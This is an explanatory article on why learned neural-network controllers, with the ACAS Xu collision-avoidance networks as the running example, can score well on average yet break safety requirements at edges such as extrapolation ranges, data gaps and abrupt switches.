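# Specification gaps in learned controllers: why a model can be accurate on average and still break safety requirements at the edges

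## Learned controllers, safety properties and the collision-avoidance example

A learned controller is a model, usually a neural network, trained on data to choose actions for a physical system. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) lists aerial navigation, autonomous vehicles and legged robots among the uses of such controllers. A learned controller can match its target behaviour in nearly every test and still break a safety requirement on a small set of inputs, which is its specification gap. These inputs often lie at an edge, meaning a region where training data were sparse or a thin region where the correct action changes abruptly.

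Research on these gaps combines control engineering with formal verification, the use of mathematical proof to establish statements about programs. Much of it uses the same test case, the neural-network version of ACAS Xu, which gives unmanned aircraft turn instructions when another aircraft comes too close.

### The control loop

A controller works in a loop. Sensors measure the state of the system, the controller turns the measurements into an action, the system responds, and the sensors measure again. Control engineers call the physical system the plant, and use the same word for the equations that describe it. The whole arrangement goes by several names, among them neural network control system and neural feedback loop, as *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) notes. Akinwande and colleagues write one turn of the loop as

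$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \big(F(x_t) + B\,u(x_t) + \epsilon\big)\,\delta$$

Here $x_t$ is the state at step $t$, $F$ describes how the state changes if the controller does nothing, and $u(x_t)$ is the network's action. The matrix $B$ determines how the action affects the state, $\epsilon$ is a disturbance within stated limits, such as a gust of wind, and $\delta$ is the length of the time step.

ACAS Xu operates in one-second steps. The aircraft carrying the system is the ownship, and the other aircraft is the intruder. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) use a simple plant in which an aircraft with speed $v$ and heading $\theta$ moves according to $\dot{x} = v\cos\theta$ and $\dot{y} = v\sin\theta$. The system's instruction, called an advisory, sets how fast the ownship's heading changes during the next second. This affects the relative position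 of the two aircraft, and therefore the controller's next inputs. A wrong advisory may do no harm because the next one corrects it, or it may start a sequence that ends in a collision.

### How engineers train a controller

Imitation is the simplest training method. Engineers collect examples of situations and an expert's correct action in each, then train a network to reproduce those actions. The expert may be a human driver or a computer program too slow or too large to run on board. The ACAS Xu networks were trained this way, with a large table of precomputed scores as the expert.

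Reinforcement learning needs no expert. Designers write a reward, a number that scores each outcome, and the controller improves by trial and error, usually in a simulator. Many versions estimate a score $Q(s,a)$, the total future reward to expect after action $a$ in state $s$ if all later actions are the best available. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, give the rule that updates it:

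$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,\max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

$R$ is the immediate reward, $\gamma$ discounts later rewards, and $T(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that the plant moves from $s$ to $s'$ under action $a$. Julian and Kochenderfer had written $T$ themselves, so they could apply the rule to every state on a grid until the scores stopped changing. This procedure, called dynamic programming, also produced the ACAS Xu table. Reinforcement learning estimates the same kind of score from the transitions the controller encounters, which makes it useful when nobody can write $T$ down.

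Engineers can also record how the plant responds to many actions, fit a model that predicts its next state, and search for a controller that does well in the model. This greatly reduces wear on the real plant. But the search favours actions whose results the model overestimates, so errors in the model become errors in the controller.

Designers can convey a rule such as "never come within 500 feet of the intruder" to a learned controller only through examples or through a penalty in the reward. The reward behind Julian and Kochenderfer's tables penalizes near collisions, but it also penalizes alerts and reversals of turn direction. Maximizing that reward balances collision risk against the penalty for alerting, so it does not rule out collisions.

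### A network made of linear pieces

The networks in this field mostly consist of rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU passes a positive number through unchanged and replaces a negative number with zero: $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, write the values of layer $i$ as

$$V_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_i V_{i-1} + B_i)$$

The vector $V_{i-1}$ holds the previous layer's values, and training sets the entries of the weight matrix $W_i$ and the bias vector $B_i$. The last layer usually omits the ReLU so that the network can produce negative scores.

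Katz and colleagues illustrate this with a network of one input $x$ and two hidden units, which computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. One unit is active when $x$ is positive and the other when $x$ is negative, but the output equals $x$ in both cases. In larger networks too, once we fix which units are active, only multiplication and addition remain, so the output is a linear function of the input plus a constant. The input space therefore splits into flat-sided regions, each with its own such function, and the functions of neighbouring regions agree where the regions meet. A network of 300 units has up to $2^{300}$ combinations of active and inactive units, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$. Far fewer occur in practice, but still too many to examine by hand.

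### ACAS Xu, from a table to 45 networks

Large commercial aircraft must carry a Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which warns pilots of nearby traffic. ACAS X, a family of successors to TCAS, replaces its hand-written rules with optimised tables. ACAS Xa is for aircraft with a pilot on board and gives climb and descent advisories. ACAS Xu is for unmanned aircraft, and researchers turned the part of it that gives turn advisories into neural networks.

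The ACAS Xu table covers seven inputs. Bak and Tran state the ranges that the networks' training covered:

| Input | Meaning | Range |
|---|---|---|
| $\rho$ | distance from ownship to intruder | 0 to 60,760 ft |
| $\theta$ | angle to the intruder, measured from the ownship's heading | $-\pi$ to $\pi$ |
| $\psi$ | heading of the intruder relative to the ownship's | $-\pi$ to $\pi$ |
| $v_{own}$ | speed of the ownship | 100 to 1,200 ft/s |
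| $v_{int}$ | speed of the intruder | 0 to 1,200 ft/s |
| $\tau$ | time until the aircraft lose vertical separation | nine values, 0 to 100 s |
| $a_{prev}$ | previous advisory | five values |

For every combination of inputs, the table holds a score for each of five advisories: clear of conflict (no turn needed), weak left and weak right (a turn of 1.5 degrees per second), and strong left and strong right (3 degrees per second). The system issues the advisory with the best score.

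Engineers replaced the table because it took too much memory. According to Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, dynamic programming produced hundreds of gigabytes of scores. Engineers thinned the grid by a factor of 180, but the remaining 120 million states still required 600 million numbers, which took up more than 2 GB. Certified aircraft computers are old and small, and certifying new ones takes a lot of time and money. Julian and colleagues put the acceptable size at under 120 MB. Memory is still a constraint. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, report that embedding the table-based system requires at least 4 GiB, while a current flight management computer has 512 MB.

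Julian and colleagues first tried other ways to compress the table. Decision trees of up to 100 MB chose a different advisory from the table in more than 6% of states. A single 2.4 MB neural network did so in only 2.02%, but it took 50 times as long as the table to compute an advisory, too slow for a system that may have to handle 30 intruders within a second. So they trained a separate small network for each of the 45 combinations of five previous advisories and nine values of $\tau$, with the remaining five variables as inputs. Only one network runs for any given state, and the array was slightly faster than the table.

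The 45 networks that Katz and colleagues analysed each have 300 ReLU units, in six hidden layers of 50. Each network has about 13,300 weights and biases. All 45 have about 600,000, a thousandth as many numbers as the table contains, and take up less than 3 MB. In these networks the lowest score marks the best advisory, whereas Julian and colleagues use the highest.

All of these networks are research prototypes, not the certified product. Katz and colleagues call theirs an early prototype, and Julian and colleagues wrote in 2018 that neural networks in safety-critical certified avionics would be unprecedented. Researchers still use the 45 networks as a standard benchmark, as in *MUC-G4* (2025), a paper on checking compressed networks.

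Because parts of ACAS X were not public, Julian and Kochenderfer also built two simplified open versions, which they call notional. HorizontalCAS (HCAS) uses 40 networks to give the same five turn advisories, and VerticalCAS (VCAS) uses nine networks to give nine climb and descent advisories. Both cover much less than the real task. Christensen and colleagues compared them with the published ACAS X standards and found that HCAS fixes both aircraft at 200 feet per second, while the standards cover speeds from 0 to 600 knots. They estimate that a table for the full range would have about 1.2 billion states, compared with 53,792 for one HCAS network. A fault in one of these networks is therefore good evidence of what compression into a network can do, but not of the collision risk of any aircraft in service.

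### Average loss and the test score

Training begins with random weights. For each training example $x_i$ the procedure compares the network's output $f(x_i)$ with the target $y_i$, converts the error into a number with a loss function $\ell$, and adjusts the weights to reduce the average:

$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\big(f(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

In practice, training averages over one batch of examples at a time. Every example counts equally in $L$, so when $N$ is 120 million, even large errors on a few hundred of them hardly change $L$.

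The choice of $\ell$ matters too. Squared error, which is typically used, rewards scores that are numerically close to the table's. But in many states the two best advisories have nearly the same score, so a tiny error can swap them. With squared error, Julian and colleagues' network reproduced only 72–74% of the table's turning advisories. When they raised the penalty for scoring the best advisory too low or any other too high, the share rose to 90–94%. Overall agreement was still higher, at about 98%, probably because "clear of conflict" is the right advisory in most states and the network seldom misses it.

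Engineers normally set aside part of the data before training and test the trained network on it. The score on this held-out data estimates the network's average performance on new inputs from the training distribution, meaning the kinds of inputs in the training data and how often each occurs. Engineers can't tell from a score of 98% which inputs make up the other 2% or how bad the errors on them are.

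The collision-avoidance networks are unusual because the table lists the correct answer for every state on the grid. Christensen and colleagues train and test on the whole table, and argue that the task is to compress a known function, with no unseen data to generalise to. The percentages in this literature (97.9% correct advisories for HCAS and 94.9% for VCAS in Julian and Kochenderfer's version) are therefore best read as the share of table states the network gets right. They do not cover the continuous space between grid points, where real aircraft will nearly always be.

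### Safety properties and the specification gap

A performance target concerns how often or how well something happens. Julian and colleagues ran ten million simulated encounters with sensor noise to estimate the probability of a near mid-air collision. Julian and Kochenderfer define this as separation of less than 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The estimate was 1.472 per 10,000 encounters for the table and 1.451 for the final set of networks, so by this measure the networks are slightly safer than the table they imitate.

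A safety property is a statement that something bad never happens. Akinwande and colleagues express it with sets. Let $X_t$ contain every state the system can be in at step $t$, given all permitted starting states and disturbances, and let $A_t$ contain the unsafe states. The property holds if

$$X_t \cap A_t = \emptyset \quad \text{for every } t = 0, \dots, T$$

This formula contains no frequencies. If the bad event occurs, it occurs at a definite moment and nothing afterwards undoes it, so a single run can refute the property. In those simulations, "No near mid-air collision ever occurs" was false for both the table and the networks.

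A specification is a set of requirements written precisely enough to check. If $X$ is the set of admissible inputs, the specification gap of a controller $f$ with a small average error is

$$G = \{\, x \in X : f(x) \text{ breaks the specification} \,\}$$

Katz and colleagues found an input for which one ACAS Xu network breaks a requirement. When vertical separation is large and the previous advisory was "weak left", the network should advise either "clear of conflict" or "weak left" again, but for this input it gave a different advisory.

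What belongs to $G$ depends on the specification as much as on the network. Christensen and colleagues use a very strict specification, which requires the output to agree with the table in every discrete state. Their HCAS networks agree in 99.65% of states on average, so $G$ still contains about 7,500 of the 2.15 million states that the 40 networks cover together. Many of these disagreements may be harmless, such as a weak turn in place of a strong one when the intruder is far away. A specification that forbids only collisions would exclude the harmless ones from $G$, but it would include cases where the network matches the table and the table itself is wrong. It is also harder to check, because it applies to whole flights. Bak and Tran checked it and found encounters in which the early prototype fails even with perfect sensors and an intruder that flies straight.

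## Why learned models go wrong near the edges of their data

There are three kinds of edges. Some lie beyond the sampled range, such as speeds higher than any in the training data. Some lie inside the range but in gaps with few or no training examples. Others are points where the right action changes abruptly, for example from a left turn to a right turn. Errors arise differently at each kind of edge, so a remedy for one may not help with another.

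### Beyond the sampled range

A ReLU network has finitely many linear regions, so the outermost ones extend without limit and the output must follow a straight line far enough from the data. This argument does not show how soon the output becomes linear. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained ReLU networks on curved functions, then fitted straight lines to the predictions outside the training range, along rays from the origin. $R^2$, which is 1 for a perfect linear fit, was above 0.99 every time, so the predictions became nearly linear almost as soon as they left the training range.

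Xu and colleagues also proved a rate for two-layer networks, under the idealised assumptions that the network is infinitely wide and that training takes infinitely small steps. Let $r$ be a direction and $t$ the distance from the origin along it. The slope of the output approaches a constant $\beta_r$, and

$$\left|\frac{f\big((t+h)\,r\big) - f(t\,r)}{h} - \beta_r\right| < \epsilon \quad \text{once } t \text{ is of order } 1/\epsilon$$

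In their experiments, finite networks of various depths and widths behaved the same way.

A small example shows why this matters for safety. Suppose a vehicle travelling at $v$ metres per second needs $v^2/10$ metres to stop, and engineers train a model on speeds up to 30 m/s. At 30 m/s the true distance is 90 m and the curve has slope $2v/10 = 6$. Suppose also that the model is exact at that speed and goes on in a straight line with the same slope. Above 30 m/s it predicts $90 + 6(v-30)$, so it understates the stopping distance by

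$$\frac{v^2}{10} - 90 - 6(v-30) = \frac{(v-30)^2}{10}$$

| Speed (m/s) | True distance (m) | Model's prediction (m) | Shortfall (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 90 | 90 | 0 |
| 32 | 102.4 | 102 | 0.4 |
| 35 | 122.5 | 120 | 2.5 |
| 40 | 160 | 150 | 10 |
| 50 | 250 | 210 | 40 |

If the specification allows an error of up to 1 m, the model violates it when $(v-30)^2 > 10$, which means above about 33.2 m/s. Every error is an underestimate, because the true curve bends upwards and the line does not, so a vehicle relying on this model would brake too late.

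How a network behaves outside its training range depends on its activation function, the operation each unit applies to its input. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, trained three networks on $x^2$ between $-3$ and $3$. The ReLU network extended its last slope, as in the stopping-distance example. The network of sigmoid units, which level off for large inputs, flattened out near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. The third network, which used GELU, a smoothed relative of ReLU common in language models, also grew roughly linearly in both directions. At $x = 200$, a GELU network returned about 1,100, while the true value is 40,000.

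Extrapolating in a straight line is correct if the target function is linear. Xu and colleagues found that ReLU networks extrapolate linear functions well if the training data cover all directions from the origin. Errors were much larger when one input was fixed in the training data or some inputs were restricted to one sign. Engineers can sometimes make the target linear by changing the inputs. For example, stopping distance is a linear function of $v^2$, so a model that receives $v^2$ instead of $v$ only has to extend a straight line.

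But that solution requires knowing the form of the law, which the data cannot determine. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) points out that for any finite training window and any tolerance, infinitely many processes agree to within that tolerance inside the window and differ arbitrarily outside it. Its example is sine and a polynomial approximation to it. Between $-\pi$ and $\pi$, the ninth-degree Taylor polynomial of sine differs from sine by less than 0.01. At $2\pi$, sine is zero and the polynomial is about 11.9.

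Kim (2025) refined the straight-line result in *A Special Case of Quadratic Extrapolation Under the Neural Tangent Kernel*, proving that an infinitely wide ReLU network extrapolates along a quadratic curve near the origin if all its training data lie extremely far from the origin. This case matters little in practice, since engineers usually rescale inputs so that the data surround the origin.

*Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) proves that adding one layer normalisation step, which rescales the values inside a layer to a standard mean and spread, keeps the expected output of an infinitely wide network bounded however far the input is from the data. In the paper's experiments, ordinary finite networks continued the local trend beyond the data, while normalised ones levelled off. This would protect a robot arm from an enormous voltage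 command, but a bounded output can still be badly wrong. A stopping-distance model that levelled off at 90 m would be 70 m short at 40 m/s, while one that continued in a straight line would be only 10 m short.

*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) seems to contradict the straight-line picture. Kang and colleagues tested image and text models on eight datasets and found that predictions drifted towards a constant as inputs became less familiar. This constant was close to the best single answer for the training data as a whole. They traced the drift to weaker signals inside the network, which leave the fixed bias terms to determine the output.

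Rocha and colleagues reconcile the two results by limiting each to a different kind of network. Outputs grow without bound in networks with few inputs, unbounded numerical outputs and no normalisation, while they drift to a constant in networks with high-dimensional inputs. The ACAS Xu networks, with five inputs and plain ReLU layers, are of the first kind. The system avoids the problem at least for distance, since Bak and Tran describe it as issuing "clear of conflict" whenever the intruder is beyond the training range.

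### Gaps inside the range

Training data for controllers are seldom spread evenly. In *Failing with Grace*, Vlantis, Bridgeman and Zavlanos (2023) describe a typical set-up in which a robot controller learns from points on safe trajectories that all end at the goal. They expect such a controller to be safe only around those trajectories. Existing safety guarantees often require dense data near the boundary of the safe region, where such data are hard to obtain. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, a survey by Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2025), lists poor generalisation to unfamiliar settings as a well-known weakness of learned robot policies.

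Data can cover the full range of every input and still miss some combinations of inputs. Xu and colleagues give the example of an image collection in which camels appear only in deserts. Similarly, a set of aircraft encounters might include many fast ownships and many slow intruders but hardly any encounters between the two. Checking the minimum and maximum of each input would not reveal this gap.

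Learned models can go wrong where training data is sparse, partly because the average loss counts every training example equally. If a region holds only 10 of a million examples, large errors there may barely raise the average, so training can leave them uncorrected.

Even a model that fits every example perfectly can go wrong where there is a gap in the data. Suppose the stopping-distance data include no speeds between 20 and 30 m/s. One model joins the two ends of the gap with a straight line and predicts 65 m at 25 m/s. Another extends a line of slope 4 forward from 20 m/s and a line of slope 6 back from 30 m/s. These lines meet at 25 m/s, where the model predicts 60 m. The true distance is 62.5 m, so both models exceed the 1 m tolerance, and the second is dangerous because it underestimates the distance. Test data with the same gap cannot distinguish the two models.

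D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that perform equally well on held-out data. Which one it returns depends on arbitrary choices, such as the random seed that sets the initial weights. They examined production-grade procedures in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records. In each field they trained models that differed only in such choices and ran stress tests, which use inputs designed to probe a particular behaviour. Models with nearly the same held-out score got widely different results on the stress tests.

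A mismatch between the training data and the real task would push all the models towards the same mistake. If they make different mistakes, the data do not determine the answer, and the training procedure could well have returned a good model. None of the case studies involved a controller for a physical system, so they do not show how large the effect is in such controllers, but the argument applies to any flexible model with gaps in its data.

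Engineers can look for unreliable predictions by training several models with different seeds and finding inputs on which they disagree. Agreement is weaker evidence that a prediction is right, because models with the same architecture may all continue a trend in the same wrong way. Rocha and colleagues report groups of networks that were confident and wrong on inputs far from their training data.

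### Switches and the angle wrap

The output of a ReLU network changes continuously with its input, so it cannot move from one value to another without passing through the values between. This is a serious limitation when the correct action changes abruptly. For a vehicle approaching an obstacle, the correct command might be hard left if the obstacle is slightly to the right of centre and hard right if it is slightly to the left. A network that outputs a steering angle and gets both cases right must output zero for some position in between, which steers the vehicle straight into the obstacle.

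The collision-avoidance networks avoid this particular failure because they output scores, and the best-scoring advisory can change abruptly even though the scores change smoothly. The remaining danger is that it changes in the wrong place. Let $g(x)$ be the table's score for a left turn minus its score for a right turn, so that the advisory should switch where $g(x) = 0$. If $g$ has slope $s$ at that point and the network's value of $g$ is off by $\epsilon$, the switch moves by about

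$$\Delta x \approx \frac{\epsilon}{|s|}$$

For example, if $g$ changes by 0.01 per degree, an error of 0.05 moves the switch between advisories by 5 degrees. The network picks the wrong advisory throughout that strip. The two advisories have nearly equal scores in the table there, so the mistake is minor by that measure, but it still breaks a specification that requires the network to agree with the table.

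The two angles in HCAS create a further problem. Each runs from $-180$ to $180$ degrees, so the two ends of the network's input range represent the same direction. When an intruder almost directly behind the ownship drifts 2 degrees to one side, the input may jump from $179$ to $-179$. An ordinary network's structure doesn't make its outputs match at the two ends. Training has to fit each end separately, with data on only one side of it, and any mismatch produces a switch that should not exist. An angle crosses this boundary in one of the collision sequences that Bak and Tran found in the ACAS Xu prototype.

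Christensen and colleagues suggest that the angle wrap is one reason their HCAS networks were harder to train than their VCAS networks, which have no angle inputs. Across the configurations they tried, the median share of wrong table states was one to two orders of magnitude lower for VCAS. They also suggest another reason, which is that each VCAS network had about 75 times as many training points. However, their final networks show the opposite pattern, with disagreement in 2.23% of states for VCAS and only 0.35% for HCAS. The wrap is a plausible source of error, but these figures do not show how much error it causes.

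They propose replacing each angle $\theta$ with the pair $(\sin\theta, \cos\theta)$, but leave this to future work. An angle of 179 degrees becomes roughly $(0.017, -1)$ and $-179$ degrees becomes $(-0.017, -1)$, so nearby directions have nearby inputs and the artificial jump disappears. If the correct advisory itself changes from left to right as the intruder crosses the ownship's tail, the network still has to fit that switch.

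### Breaking a physical law that the data obeyed

A model can also break a law that all its training examples obeyed. Qin, Dvijotham and colleagues (2019), in *Verification of Non-Linear Specifications for Neural Networks*, showed this with a simulated pendulum slowed by friction. Its state consists of the horizontal position $w$, the height $h$ and the angular velocity $\omega$. For a pendulum of mass $m$ and length $l$, with gravitational acceleration $g$, the energy is

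$$E(w, h, \omega) = mgh + \tfrac{1}{2}ml^2\omega^2$$

A neural network predicts the next state $(w', h', \omega')$ from the current one. Friction can only remove energy, so every prediction should satisfy

$$E(w', h', \omega') \le E(w, h, \omega)$$

The usual loss does not enforce this. It measures how far the predicted state is from the true one, and treats an error that adds energy like an equally large error that removes it. If the predicted angular velocity is too high by $e$, and the rest of the prediction is right, the predicted energy is too high by

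$$ml^2\omega' e + \tfrac{1}{2}ml^2e^2$$

where $\omega'$ is the true next value. The prediction obeys the law only if this excess is no larger than the energy that friction removed during the step. With $m = l = 1$ and $\omega' = 2$, an error of 0.01 adds about 0.02 units of energy. If friction removed 0.01 units, the model has created energy from nothing. When the pendulum hangs at rest there is no margin at all, and any error in angular velocity breaks the law.

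Qin and colleagues compared two models with similar accuracy on test data. They trained both to minimise prediction error, but added a penalty for violating the energy rule when training model A. Around each test point they drew a small box of nearby states and tried to prove that the rule held throughout the box. At the largest box size they succeeded for 64.16% of test points with model A and 34.53% with model B. These figures understate how often the rule holds, because the method can fail to prove something true. With smaller boxes, they could also search a fine grid of states exhaustively. This search confirmed the rule for 73.98% of test points with model A, so even with the added penalty, the model broke the rule near about a quarter of them.

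The difference between the models appeared when Qin and colleagues fed each model's predictions back into it for 200 steps. Model A's pendulum followed the true motion closely and came to rest, while model B's kept swinging. Test accuracy alone would have given an engineer no reason to prefer model A.

The test points came from the same distribution as the training data, so a model can break a law even on inputs like those it was trained on. There is even less reason to expect the law to hold outside that distribution. A penalty acts only on the states where training evaluates it, and *Extrapolation across Phase Transitions with Polynomial and Kernel Regression* (2026) cites several studies in which networks extrapolated poorly even with the governing equations in the loss. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) states the pendulum requirement for every possible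 state, which is far stronger than requiring it only within boxes around test points.

### What more data and larger networks change

If engineers collect stopping distances up to 40 m/s instead of 30, the model's final slope becomes 8 and its shortfall becomes $(v-40)^2/10$. The model then breaks the 1 m tolerance above 43.2 m/s instead of 33.2, and the error grows just as fast beyond the new edge. A larger network does not help, because its extra regions fall where the data are and the outermost ones still extend without limit. Only data covering every admissible speed would eliminate this edge, and the model would still have errors between samples.

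Those errors shrink quickly. A straight line between two samples a distance $\Delta$ apart departs from a smooth curve $f$ by at most

$$\frac{\Delta^2}{8}\,\max|f''|$$

For the stopping distance, $f'' = 0.2$, so samples 10 m/s apart allow an error of up to 2.5 m, and samples 5 m/s apart allow up to 0.625 m. Halving the spacing divides the error by four, but no finite spacing makes it zero. Real networks do somewhat worse. Rocha and colleagues trained 24 networks on $x^2$, and 23 had a larger maximum error than the formula gives for the number of straight pieces they used.

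More data and more units reduce error in different ways. When Rocha and colleagues kept a network at 12 hidden units and increased the samples from 5 to 150, the error fell from 0.399 to 0.052. The network used only 12 bends instead of 10, so most of the improvement came from placing the bends better. More units allow more bends, but the number required grows steeply with the number of inputs. To reach an error $\epsilon$ with $d$ inputs, a network needs on the order of $\epsilon^{-d/2}$ linear pieces. Cutting the error tenfold takes about 3 times as many pieces for one input and about 300 times as many for the five inputs of an ACAS Xu network.

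At a switch, average error and worst-case error come apart completely. Suppose the correct output jumps from 0 to 1, and the network replaces the jump with a ramp of width $b$ centred on it. The squared error, added up across the ramp, is

$$2\int_0^{b/2}\left(\frac{1}{2} - \frac{x}{b}\right)^2 dx = \frac{b}{12}$$

More samples near the jump and more units can make $b$ arbitrarily small, and the total error shrinks with it. But the largest error stays at one half, because a continuous function must be off by at least half the jump's height on one side or the other.

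The work of Christensen and colleagues is a practical test of these limits because they trained on every state in the table and had no more grid data to add. Errors remained in both HCAS and VCAS. Networks with three to five hidden layers did best, and deeper ones did worse, probably because they are harder to train. Widening the layers beyond 50 to 100 units barely improved the median error, and results varied more between repeated training runs. Christensen and colleagues take that variation as a sign that wide networks have many equally good solutions, which is how D'Amour and colleagues define underspecification.

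## Why average scores and random tests miss violations

Errors at an edge can be large, but they affect few of the inputs in a typical test set, so an average score hides them and a random test seldom includes the inputs that cause them. Even a test with enough inputs may sample them from conditions that differ from those the controller's own actions will create.

### What a mean error permits

Let $E$ be the size of a model's error on a randomly drawn input. Markov's inequality limits how often a quantity that is never negative can be large:

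$$P(E \ge a) \le \frac{\text{mean of } E}{a}$$

Two models can have the same mean error even though only one meets the specification. If the tolerance is 1 m, a model that is wrong by 0.1 m on every input never breaks the specification. A model that is exact on 99% of inputs and wrong by 10 m on the rest also has a mean error of 0.1 m, but it breaks the specification on 1% of inputs. With a mean error of 0.1 m, at most 0.1/10, or 1%, of inputs can have an error of 10 m or more, and the second model reaches that limit.

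The stopping-distance model, which continues in a straight line above 30 m/s, is a less extreme case. Suppose 99.9% of the test speeds are below 30 m/s and the model errs by 0.1 m on each of them. The other 0.1% lie evenly between 30 and 40 m/s, where the mean error is

$$\frac{1}{10}\int_{30}^{40}\frac{(v-30)^2}{10}\,dv \approx 3.33 \text{ m}$$

The mean over the whole test set is then $0.999 \times 0.1 + 0.001 \times 3.33 \approx 0.103$ m, compared with 0.100 m without the fast cases. The two means are the same to the nearest centimetre, although the model is 10 m short at 40 m/s and exceeds the 1 m tolerance in about two-thirds of the fast tests.

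Squared error gives more weight to large mistakes. In this example, the fast tests raise the mean squared error from 0.01 to about 0.03 m², which an engineer might notice, but only if the test set contains fast cases.

Another option is to report the worst outcomes separately. In *Risk Verification of Stochastic Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, Cleaveland, Lindemann and colleagues (2022) give each run a robustness value, which measures how far the run stayed from breaking the requirement. A small racing car whose closest approach to a wall is 1 m has a robustness of 1. They then apply risk metrics such as conditional value-at-risk, the average over a chosen worst share of outcomes. For the stopping-distance tests, the average error over the worst 0.1% is about 3.3 m, far more than 0.1 m. Using a smaller share moves the figure from the mean towards the worst case but leaves fewer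 runs to estimate it from.

### What a clean record establishes

Suppose a controller fails with probability $p$ on each of $N$ independent runs. It passes them all with probability $(1-p)^N$. If $p$ were large, a clean record would be a surprising piece of luck, so statisticians rule out every $p$ for which that probability is below 5%. The largest value that remains satisfies

$$(1-p)^N = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/N} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{N} \approx \frac{3}{N}$$

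This is the rule of three. After $N$ runs without a failure, the failure rate is below $3/N$ with 95% confidence. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, call the approximation very accurate for large $N$. At 100 runs, the exact bound is 2.95% and the rule gives 3%. For 99% confidence, the bound is about $4.6/N$.

The rule is common in medicine, where a surgeon may have done a new operation many times without a complication. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a note for surgeons, warns against concluding from such a record that the operation is safe. After 100 operations with no complication, the true complication rate could still be 3%.

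Simulation studies of ACAS Xu have used 1.5 million encounters. If none of them ended in a collision, the rule of three would give an upper bound on the collision rate of $3/1{,}500{,}000 = 2 \times 10^{-6}$, or one in 500,000 encounters. A fleet with ten million encounters a year could still have up to 20 collisions annually. A system that does cause collisions can also pass a test of this size. When Bak and Tran simulated encounters in which the aircraft were losing vertical separation, at least 93 of their 100 batches of 1.5 million flights contained no collision, although other batches did.

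This kind of testing requires a lot of driving when the target crash rate is very low. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, imagine a company for which one crash outweighs the benefit of 100 million miles of faultless driving, so its cars are worth deploying only if they crash less often than that. By the rule of three, the company would need 300 million miles without a crash to show this. The same version of the software has to drive all of those miles, so if engineers retrain the controller after a failure, the count starts again from zero.

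The calculation also assumes that the runs are drawn independently from the conditions in which the controller will operate. This is often false for a learned controller because its own actions help determine those conditions.

### Mistakes that change the next input

An engineer who trains a controller by imitation usually tests it on situations from the expert's own runs. Once in use, the controller makes a small mistake and ends up in a situation that the expert would have avoided and the training data doesn't cover. For example, a driving model trained on a careful driver's runs may have no training images from the edge of the road.

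Let $\epsilon$ be the probability, at every step, that the controller departs from the expert's action in a state from the expert's runs, and let a run last $T$ steps. Until its first mistake, the controller visits the same states as the expert, so the chance that the first mistake happens at step $t$ is at most $\epsilon$. In the worst case the controller never recovers and gets every later step wrong too, which makes $T-t+1$ mistakes. The expected number of mistakes is therefore at most

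$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\epsilon\,(T-t+1) = \epsilon\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2} \le T^2\epsilon$$

If each mistake affected only its own step, the expected number of mistakes would be $T\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $T = 100$, $T\epsilon$ is 0.1 and $T^2\epsilon$ is 10. The sum itself is about 5. Roughly one run in ten contains a mistake, and in the worst case such a run is wrong for about half its length. The score on the expert's data is 99.9% whether or not a mistake affects later steps.

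Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed this quadratic growth. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, note that some problems really do produce it, so no better general bound exists for this kind of training. They also give a bound that depends on how easily a mistake can be put right. Let $u$ be the most that a single mistake can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards, and measure $\epsilon$ on the states that the controller itself visits. The extra cost is then at most

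$$u\,T\,\epsilon$$

If the expert can undo any mistake in five steps, the figure for the same $\epsilon$ and $T$ is 0.5. If the expert cannot undo a mistake, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the bound is again quadratic in $T$. For a collision-avoidance system, both cases can occur in one encounter, because a wrong turn matters much less 60 seconds before the aircraft meet than 5 seconds before.

Ross and colleagues' remedy, called DAgger (for "dataset aggregation"), collects data where the controller actually goes:

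1. Record the expert and train a first controller on the recording.
2. Let the controller run, and record the states it visits.
3. Ask the expert for the correct action in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to the data, retrain on everything, and return to step 2.

The researchers tested DAgger on a racing game in which the track floats in space and the kart can fall off. The controller steered five times a second from a small version of the game image, and each round added one lap, or about 1,000 examples. With ordinary imitation, more laps from the human expert did not improve the controller, because the laps were nearly all alike and none showed how to recover. After 15 rounds of DAgger, the kart no longer fell off. In a second game, the imitation-trained character often got stuck against obstacles because the expert always jumped well before reaching one, so the data contained no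 example of how to get away from it.

DAgger needs an expert that can supply an action for any state, including dangerous ones. This is hard to arrange with a human driver but easy with the ACAS Xu table. The ACAS Xu networks learned from the table's whole grid, including situations that a well-flown aircraft would avoid, so they are less exposed to compounding errors. But their agreement score counts every grid state equally, while real flights visit some states far more often than others, so 98% agreement with the table does not mean a 2% error rate per second of flight.

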